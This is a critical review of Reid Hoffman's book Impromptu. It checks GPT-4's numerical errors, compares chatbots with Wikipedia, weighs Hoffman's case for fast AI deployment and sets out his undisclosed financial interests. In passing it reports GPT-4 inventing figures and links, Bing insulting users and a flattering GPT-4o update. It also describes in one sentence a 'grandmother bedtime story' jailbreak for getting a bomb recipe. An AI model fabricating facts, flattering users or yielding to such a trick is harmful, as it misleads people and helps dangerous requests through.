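The Netflix figure is far too high. Standard-definition video uses roughly a gigabyte an hour, so an exabyte would last about a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. High definition uses around three times as much data, which would cut that to about 38,000 years. GPT-4's answer would be right only if an hour of Netflix fit into 1.3 megabytes, which is less than most songs take up as MP3 files.

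The daily total is wrong as well, though it looks more reasonable. IDC's estimate for 2020 was about 64 zettabytes. On a straight line from 64 to 175 over five years, 2022 is two-fifths of the way along:

64 + 0.4 × (175 − 64) ≈ 108 zettabytes a year, or about 297 exabytes a day.

GPT-4's figure was therefore about a quarter too high. It would be right if the world had produced 111 zettabytes in 2020, but the reply didn't state the 2020 total it used, so a reader would have had to look up that year's total to find the mistake.

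Hoffman doesn't describe his check. He may have confirmed the 175 zettabytes, which is a real forecast, and assumed that the arithmetic was right. His broader point, that there is far too much information for anyone to follow, doesn't depend on either number. But he knew that GPT-4 made things up, warned it not to, checked the answer and still printed two errors, one of which he could have found by redoing the arithmetic.

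### "Good enough knowledge"

Hoffman opens his chapter on hallucinations with mid-2000s complaints about Wikipedia that at first seem to be about ChatGPT. A Harvard researcher advises people to double-check everything, and an editor jokes that we can now get the wrong answer faster than our parents could find a pencil. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, has called it "good enough knowledge, depending on what your purpose is," and Hoffman thinks LLMs have already reached that level.

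Hoffman argues that Wikipedia succeeded because it was free, easy to access and far broader than any printed encyclopedia. Having more readers also improved it, because more people could find mistakes. LLMs can answer an even wider range of questions, and faster. He also wants people to compare LLMs' error rate with the errors they already accept elsewhere before deciding it's too high.

That last request is fair. The history is weaker evidence, because critics of a new technology are sometimes right, and Hoffman chose a case where they worried too much.

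The bigger difficulty is that Wikipedia became trustworthy partly through features that GPT-4 lacked. As Hoffman explains in his journalism chapter, Wikipedia's readers can follow an article's sources, see who edited it and find out which edits other people disputed. GPT-4 gave him answers with no edit history and sometimes with fake links. An editor can also fix a date on Wikipedia for every later reader, whereas after Hoffman noticed GPT-4's mistake about TripAdvisor, the next person to ask about Paul English could still get the same wrong answer. Developers can use complaints to train a better model, but that is slower and less certain than editing a page.

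Chatbots now often search the web and cite what they find, which makes them more like Wikipedia. The citations help only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. The EBU study found serious sourcing problems in nearly a third of answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. Most Wikipedia readers probably ignore the footnotes too, but they benefit from the few who read them, whereas a chatbot's answer is often seen only by the user who asked for it.

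Whether GPT-4 is good enough therefore depends heavily on "what your purpose is." It was good enough to give Hoffman questions for a podcast guest, since a bad question does almost no harm, but not to supply the guest's biography.

### Did the error rate fall?

Hoffman predicted that hallucination rates would probably be much lower "in a year or two". He based this on a January 2022 OpenAI paper in which training on human feedback cut the rate from 41 percent for GPT-3 to 17 percent for a model called InstructGPT.

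He was probably right about the direction. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent that summer. But more than two years after the book came out, one in five answers in the wider EBU test still had serious accuracy problems. These figures also cover outdated information and misreported sources, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's rates.

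A more recent British test suggests that the remaining errors are harder to see. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a person who asks only once can't notice.

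Hoffman noted that a human research assistant will often warn you when unsure, while GPT-4 doesn't. This lack of warning may have become a bigger problem, since the chatbots in the EBU and BBC tests declined to answer only 0.5 percent of questions, down from 3 percent in the first round.

Hoffman thought journalism's habits of verification and correction were "perfectly suited" to catching these mistakes. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, an American filmmaker and author, published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*. Within a week, the *New York Times* asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed that AI had made them up. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to words the book attributed to them. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he thought it still represented his views.

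Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude, and he took responsibility for the errors. He said that he had marked in his notes which information came from AI and had sent those claims to a fact-checker. Hoffman recommends roughly this much care, but errors still got through. Fact-checkers usually assume that an author has copied a direct quotation from somewhere, so they look for mistakes in the text around it. When an author uses AI, somebody has to find every quotation in its original source, which is feasible but takes up some of the time that the AI saved.

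### The blurry JPEG

Hoffman doesn't want to get rid of invention altogether. He points out that when a person makes things up on purpose, we call it imagination. He hopes for a model that is factual in some settings and imaginative in others, and makes clear which it is doing.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang was less impressed by this kind of imagination. In a *New Yorker* essay that Hoffman quotes, he called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web." A JPEG saves space by discarding detail from an image, and Chiang thought that ChatGPT similarly kept an approximation of the text it was trained on. He thought this explained both its errors and its knack for blending unrelated things, such as a lament for a sock lost in the dryer that begins "When in the course of human events." He argued that such blending only repackages existing information.

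Hoffman calls the sock passage an imitation of the Constitution, but those words open the Declaration of Independence. People make plausible errors too.

Hoffman replies to Chiang that repackaging describes an enormous share of human innovation, in the arts and elsewhere. He adds that an LLM can bring together facts scattered over many web pages, such as which cities of more than a million people have had female mayors. Chiang could agree that this is useful without accepting that the model creates anything. This second reply also depends on the model getting each fact right, which is hard for a blurry copy. The first reply is stronger, because if new work usually comes from combining old material, a blurry memory doesn't by itself stop a model from making something new.

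### The donated kidney

In a good test case from the creativity chapter, a friend of Hoffman's who is an experienced television and magazine writer asked GPT-4 for a scene between an engaged couple, Sara and Dan, at breakfast in Spain. Dan knows Sara has a secret and wants to get it out of her without asking directly. The friend thought the dialogue was terrible. The couple tell each other how sweet they are for most of a page before Dan finally asks, "Who is Paul?"

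The writer thought an affair would be too predictable, so he told GPT-4 to continue the story without one, and without a former boyfriend, a hidden relative or a colleague. In the next version, Paul had given Sara a kidney. The writer hadn't expected that, and for the first time he wanted to know what happened next. When he asked why Paul was still in touch, GPT-4 wrote that Paul had cancer in his remaining kidney and was asking Sara to help find a donor.

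The writer took over from there. He thought Dan might turn out to be the best match, or Paul might be in love with Sara, and the story could be a romantic comedy or a thriller. He called GPT-4 his "truffle pig" because it found an idea worth developing but couldn't develop it.

This is one of the book's most convincing examples of amplification, partly because the writer is so rude about the dialogue. It also shows how much he contributed, since he rejected the obvious answers before GPT-4 came up with a better one, and he recognized that it was better. Someone with less experience might have kept the affair, or the dialogue. When he asked GPT-4 to plan a season of a show he was developing, the result was like an average of existing series and too obvious to use, but it gave him some ideas.

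A twist that helps one writer may be less valuable if thousands of writers ask the same model for twists. When Hoffman asked GPT-4 about its worst effects on culture, its list included a market full of "bland and repetitive products". The kidney scene comes from only one writer, so it can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare many writers' stories with and without AI, judging both how good each story is and how much the stories resemble each other.

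### Artists' consent

GPT-4's suggestions for protecting culture included celebrating human creativity. Hoffman objected that festivals and ribbons won't earn anyone a living. He called for creative thinking about economics and policy but didn't say what the policies might be.

Hoffman takes up the complaint that AI companies train on artists' work without permission. He quotes Ben Zhao, a computer scientist, on artists who need to post their work online to find clients but are afraid of "feeding this monster that becomes more and more like them." Zhao's answer was Glaze, a tool that changes an image's pixels in ways people can't see but an image generator can detect. A model trained on the altered images learns the wrong style. If the artist Karla Ortiz posted paintings altered with Glaze, a request for a picture in her style would produce a mixture of her work and, for example, Jackson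 Pollock's. Ortiz said, "We're taking our consent back."

Hoffman calls the fear reasonable and Glaze a reasonable and creative response. He compares the dispute to the arrival of photography, which disrupted some painters' careers, though painters and photographers both went on to do wonderful work. But cameras weren't built from painters' pictures, whereas image generators learn from the work of the artists they compete with. Artists also have to do the work of protecting their pictures with Glaze, and it can't protect pictures that a company has already collected. Hoffman doesn't discuss whether the company should have asked artists for permission or paid them.

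## The book's optimism, Hoffman's interests and the reviews

Hoffman's comparison of image generators to early photography is typical of how he sees technology. In the last two chapters of *Impromptu* he makes a general case for moving ahead quickly with AI. He doesn't set it out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans became what they are by making and using tools, so new technology expresses human nature and needn't threaten it.
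2. People feared earlier technologies too, and although some of those fears came true, the benefits were much larger.
3. Delay has costs, because poverty, disease and climate change continue while people wait.
4. Nobody can tell which rules a new technology needs until many people have used it, and companies can fix software quickly when it goes wrong.

Hoffman concludes that society should develop AI boldly, give millions of people access to it, and write the rules while learning from their experience.

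Hoffman accepts some regulation. "Zero regulation is only possible in a world where there is zero progress," he writes, just after making the same point about zero risk. He objects to bans that come before anyone has seen a harm, and to people who expect AI to be free of errors when no existing system is.

### Homo techne

*Homo sapiens* means roughly "wise human." Hoffman prefers *Homo techne*, because he thinks people are unique in how they use intelligence to build things. He and GPT-4 discuss the two-million-year-old stone tools of Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, which let early humans butcher animals, and fire, which let them cook and gave them a place to gather. Better food may have supported bigger brains, and making tools may have exercised them. In Hoffman's account, tools helped produce human intelligence as well as resulting from it.

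This is plausible, but one of his main examples is weak. Lucy is a 3.2-million-year-old skeleton that Donald Johanson found in Ethiopia in 1974. Hoffman tells GPT-4 that counting her as part of humankind made tool use more important than brainpower in how we see ourselves. But Johanson found no tools with Lucy. She became famous because she had a small brain and walked upright, which showed that upright walking came long before large brains. Archaeologists have since found stone tools of about the same age in Kenya, so her species may have used them.

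Even a correct account of human origins isn't enough to decide which tools to build next. For example, nerve gas is a tool, but a toolmaking species can decide not to make it. Hoffman also writes that the people of 2060 will "arguably be more human than us" because of the technological changes they will have experienced. If being human means using technology, this is true by definition, but they could still be worse off than we are.

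### The 1920s

Hoffman's main historical example is the United States after the First World War. Armies had used tanks, gas and warplanes in a war that killed 23 million people, and soldiers and travelers had spread a flu that killed 20 to 50 million. Americans had reason to turn against technology, but they nearly quadrupled electricity production during the 1920s, and the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback imagined flying cars for the commuters of 1973. GPT-4 wrote that the decade's fears about technology, such as the robot uprising in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, ultimately didn't come true.

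But this story stops too early, before the Second World War, which Hoffman doesn't mention in this chapter. People in the 1920s also feared that bombers would destroy cities in the next war, and they were right. When Hoffman reminds GPT-4 that some fears have come true, it offers two much milder cases, job losses in the Industrial Revolution and modern data breaches.

Technology's good record is also weak evidence about a disaster that could happen only once, because anyone who can look back on that record lives in a world that survived, even if it survived by luck.

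Hoffman's recent statistics are better evidence that technology helps. Average life expectancy has doubled in a century, child mortality has halved in about thirty years, and American emissions of six common air pollutants have fallen by 78 percent since the Clean Air Act of 1970. But the fall in emissions is largely due to that law. Hoffman also reports that Steven Johnson, his source on life expectancy, considers policy, advocacy and regulation as important as science. These examples support using technology and regulation together, and give little reason to delay regulation.

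Hoffman qualifies his optimism with two concessions. He writes that technologies are "never neutral," because people build them with particular values in mind. A car can be a weapon or a place to sleep, but it is above all a machine for powerful, effortless travel, and it has changed the world in ways that bicycles haven't. He also grants that every change had winners and losers, starting with the people who died while others were learning to control fire.

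In the chapter on justice, Hoffman admits that predictive policing has incorporated human bias and that facial recognition has produced more false matches for people with darker skin. He wants to give AI to the people the justice system treats badly. One company he likes, JusticeText, makes software that transcribes and tags video evidence for public defenders, and more than fifty of their offices were working with it. The software is a sensible response because prosecutors often have more time and staff than public defenders to go through the footage.

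But Hoffman also tends to treat a problem as a shortage of technology. He asks GPT-4 whether an AI could have caught the fraudster Bernie Madoff sooner. GPT-4 answers that it possibly could have, because AI could spot discrepancies in Madoff's records and is harder to manipulate than people. Yet the financial analyst Harry Markopolos had already spotted the fraud. He began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, eight years before the scheme collapsed, and the agency failed to stop it.

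Hoffman especially likes GPT-4's point about manipulation, but he soon described a good counterexample. In the May 2023 Conversations with Tyler episode *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen how a user might trick a chatbot into giving a bomb recipe by pretending that his grandmother used to tell it as a bedtime story.

### Cars, drugs and recalls

If an AI diagnostic tool works, each year of delay hurts the patients it would have helped. But Hoffman mostly weighs going ahead with AI against banning it or demanding perfection, and a few months of testing before a release would do far less harm than either.

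Hoffman argues that the rules for cars and drugs grew out of years of use and measurable harm. He says he doesn't want to wait for "enough" chatbot tragedies, but he thinks nobody yet has the information to decide which rules AI needs.

Hoffman is right about the history, but it isn't encouraging. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, rather than waiting for experience to reveal its dangers. Cars fit Hoffman's pattern better, but Congress didn't create national safety standards for them until 1966, after Americans had been driving for more than half a century.

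Some useful rules don't depend on knowing the harms in advance. Hoffman notes that the developers with the best data on LLM errors have released little of it, and a law could require them to publish it. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in favor of independent audits before new systems are released, an approach closer to the rules for drugs than to the early history of cars.

Hoffman points out that Americans put up with nearly 400,000 injuries a year from texting while driving because they find smartphones so useful. This fairly describes how people behave, but a society can accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, such as those injured by someone else's texting.

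Hoffman expects AI regulation to look different from the rules for cars and drugs, partly because a digital recall can happen "with great speed and completeness." His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted some of its early users. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to six questions, which apparently solved the immediate problem.

This works for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but not once people have their own copies of the model. When OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it could return users to an earlier version without asking them to do anything. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later, before *Impromptu* came out, somebody posted it online for anyone to download. Meta couldn't get those copies back.

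A recall also can't undo harm. Hoffman's list of the tragedies that critics of AI foresee includes a depressed person who dies by suicide after consulting an LLM, and a fix the following week would be too late for that person.

The argument about recalls also conflicts with one of Hoffman's main hopes. He funded OpenAI because he wanted AI to be a "decentralized, personally empowering force," like the Lotus and Photoshop programs of the 1980s and 1990s. But those programs ran on people's own machines, and their makers couldn't change them overnight. OpenAI can recall GPT-4 completely only because it keeps control of it. Hoffman favored control when he talked to Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. He wanted open access "with safety provisions" and called open source "less safe." That choice is defensible, but it means a company sets the terms on which individuals get their new powers.

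Hoffman writes that Big Tech "actually needs to get bigger" to deal with climate change, dwindling resources and falling trust in public institutions, because problems of that size need solutions to match. But a large solution doesn't have to belong to a large company. Wikipedia, which he admires, belongs to a nonprofit. It's also unclear how bigger technology companies would restore trust in institutions. In the next chapter he reports the common complaint that Big Tech has been using AI on people without their knowledge or consent.

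### A comfortable bad future

In the last chapter, Hoffman describes an AI future that he would consider a failure. Nobody is poor, and everyone has food, housing and entertainment. People use AI to write their essays, love letters and Yelp reviews, and most let it write the prompts as well. They rely on it to pick their homes and decide when to have children. He asks GPT-4 to describe this world in the style of Henry David Thoreau, and GPT-4's Thoreau complains that the machines have made people "their pupils and their pets." The passage is one of GPT-4's better pieces of writing in the book.

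Hoffman agrees with GPT-4's Thoreau, and writes that as AI requires less of people, they will have to demand more of themselves. This is a thoughtful worry, but it's hard to reconcile with *Homo techne*, the idea that using tools makes us human. The people he worries about use more technology than anyone before them. If they have forgotten what it means to be human, as the Thoreau character claims, then being human must involve more than using tools.

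Hoffman says almost nothing about catastrophic risks from AI. He mentions articles that call for protection from "rogue AIs," then moves straight to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained that anyone could release a chatbot without permission. He doesn't discuss whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

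This is a serious gap, because regulating from experience works only if people can recover from their mistakes. Hoffman notes that more than 400 Americans a day hurt themselves in baths and showers, and that builders now follow detailed safety codes. Those codes can be improved over time because bathroom accidents are frequent and small, but a disaster that killed a large part of humanity would leave no such opportunity. Hoffman might reasonably have thought such a disaster very unlikely, but he needed to explain why.

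He was more specific with Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, where he said that developers should be liable for failures on an agreed set of safety tests, such as refusing to help make a bomb, and that users should be responsible for anything the tests didn't cover. He also wanted developers to be very careful with autonomous and self-improving systems. If someone had released a "self-evolving bot," he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today." He still thought it was dangerous to tell people that AI should slow down, because faster progress would bring better defenses.

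Hoffman and Greg Beato kept most of this argument in *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025). The subtitle comes from a question Hoffman recommends to worried workers in *Impromptu*. His website presents him as an advocate of "keeping individual users at the heart of development," an idea also found in *Impromptu*. *Superagency* again defends releasing AI to many people and improving it as problems appear, and one chapter is titled "Innovation Is Safety." The book deals more directly with opponents, including "doomers," who think AI could destroy humanity. Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer," an optimist who wants broad public participation. He discusses the catastrophic risk more openly than in *Impromptu*, but his advice is much the same.

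### What Hoffman owned

Hoffman stood to make a lot of money from the future he was recommending, and he is open about much of this. In the chapter on his own work, he predicts "dozens of eleven-figure exits" by the end of the decade, meaning sales or public offerings of AI companies at more than $10 billion each. He then lists some of the AI companies he has backed, but leaves out several of his most important connections.

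| Interest | Disclosed in *Impromptu* | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | He was one of its first funders, in 2015 | He sat on its board until March 2023 |
| Microsoft | He sits on its board (in a footnote) | |
| JusticeText | He is an angel investor | |
| Tome, Coda, Adept, Cresta, Nauto, Nuro, Aurora | He has backed them as an investor at Greylock | |
| Inflection AI | Nothing | He co-founded it in 2022 |
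| Joby Aviation | Nothing, although he praises it | He helped take it public and joined its board |

The OpenAI board seat is the most serious omission. Hoffman gave it up the month the book came out, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with the AI companies he invested in. So he helped govern OpenAI while he wrote most of a book that praises its products and its approach to safety. When he complained that developers had published little data about errors, he was probably still on the board of one of them.

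The Computer History Museum introduced Hoffman as a cofounder of Inflection AI at an event about *Impromptu* later that year. Inflection launched its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, and Hoffman described it to Cowen as "a personal AI for your life." *Impromptu* predicts that most professionals will soon need an AI assistant, and its readers might have wanted to know that Hoffman's own company was building one.

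In the *Homo techne* chapter, Hoffman writes that companies like Joby Aviation are about to make Gernsback's flying car a reality. Joby went public in August 2021 by merging with Reinvent Technology Partners, a shell company that Hoffman had set up with Mark Pincus and Michael Thompson to take a start-up public. He could have disclosed this in a footnote, as he did with Microsoft.

Some of Hoffman's disclosed investments did less well than his descriptions suggest. He recommends Tome for making presentations in two chapters, but the company closed its slide product in 2025 and turned to sales software. He describes Adept as a way for non-engineers to design and manufacture objects, although its broader aim was an AI that could operate any software. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its staff in 2024.

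Hoffman's financial interests don't show that he was insincere. Someone who expects AI to do great good has a reason to invest in it, so the belief may well have come before the money. His arguments are also right or wrong regardless of his interests. A digital recall would not work on downloaded models, and delay would have drawbacks, whether or not he had invested in AI.

Hoffman's interests matter more where readers have to trust his judgment. Readers can't see the GPT-4 replies he threw away, or compare the start-ups he praises with competitors he doesn't mention. Greylock, which invests in AI, also put part of the introduction on its website, so the book was useful publicity for the firm.

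### Reviews and sales

*Impromptu* is described as a *Wall Street Journal* best seller on its Audible page, and Cowen told his listeners the same. It evidently sold well, but much of the early coverage consisted of announcements, summaries and interviews. Tiwari's *GPT-4 Co-Writes First Book* (2023) introduced it to readers of a data science website as a sign of the chatbot's talent. Fortune's podcast hosts praised it while interviewing Hoffman.

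Michael Attard, a retired Canadian teacher living in South Korea, gave a more independent opinion in *Gwangju News*. He liked that the book was easy to read and that Hoffman consistently presented drawbacks along with benefits, and he thought Hoffman was probably right about AI. But he found the book "more of an optimistic prediction rather than a deductive conclusion," and somewhat dismissive of people's fears about their jobs.

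Attard was less impressed by GPT-4. He noticed that it gave many of the same advantages and disadvantages whatever the topic. When Hoffman asked about body cameras for police, it listed transparency and trust as advantages and privacy and data security as concerns, which Attard called basic. It advised voters in a future full of fake news to check sources and think critically, and he found nothing new in that either.

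Some of the imaginary interviews support his criticism. In one, the philosopher Donatella di Cesare tells the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro what philosophy should be. Eight sentences in one reply begin "I think that philosophy should be," and three of them continue "humble and cautious." Hoffman picked which version to print, so this was presumably one of the better ones. In another, Ostrom tells Hayek that "AI is a branch of artificial intelligence" and twice refers to "a AI system." These errors probably arose because somebody changed "generative AI" to "AI" throughout, although Hoffman doesn't mark that interview as edited.

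Hoffman himself became more critical of GPT-4's questions. In the book he admires its "nice set of questions" for a podcast guest and excuses the generic ones. Two months later he told Cowen that its questions were "kind of vanilla" and that his attempts to get good ones had been a "complete failure." Cowen suggested asking for the weirdest question it could imagine. Hoffman agreed to try, but expected that either of them could come up with a better one in a minute or two.

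Cowen interviewed Hoffman about AI rather than reviewing the book, and asked him whether the First Amendment should protect a book written with an LLM. Hoffman answered that the model should have no such right, but that he could claim it as co-author because "It's what I say." Cowen objected that a company could pay someone a quarter to add three words to an AI's text and claim the same protection. Hoffman replied that people can already pay someone else to say things for them, and that doing so wouldn't give the LLM any rights. His answer makes sense for *Impromptu*, where he chose the material and wrote much of it, but it doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute to claim that protection.

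Attard calls Hoffman a venture capitalist and a billionaire but doesn't discuss whether his investments affected the book. An unsigned page on PrometheusRoot, a website that catalogs books about AI, raises his conflicts of interest and calls GPT-4's replies generic.
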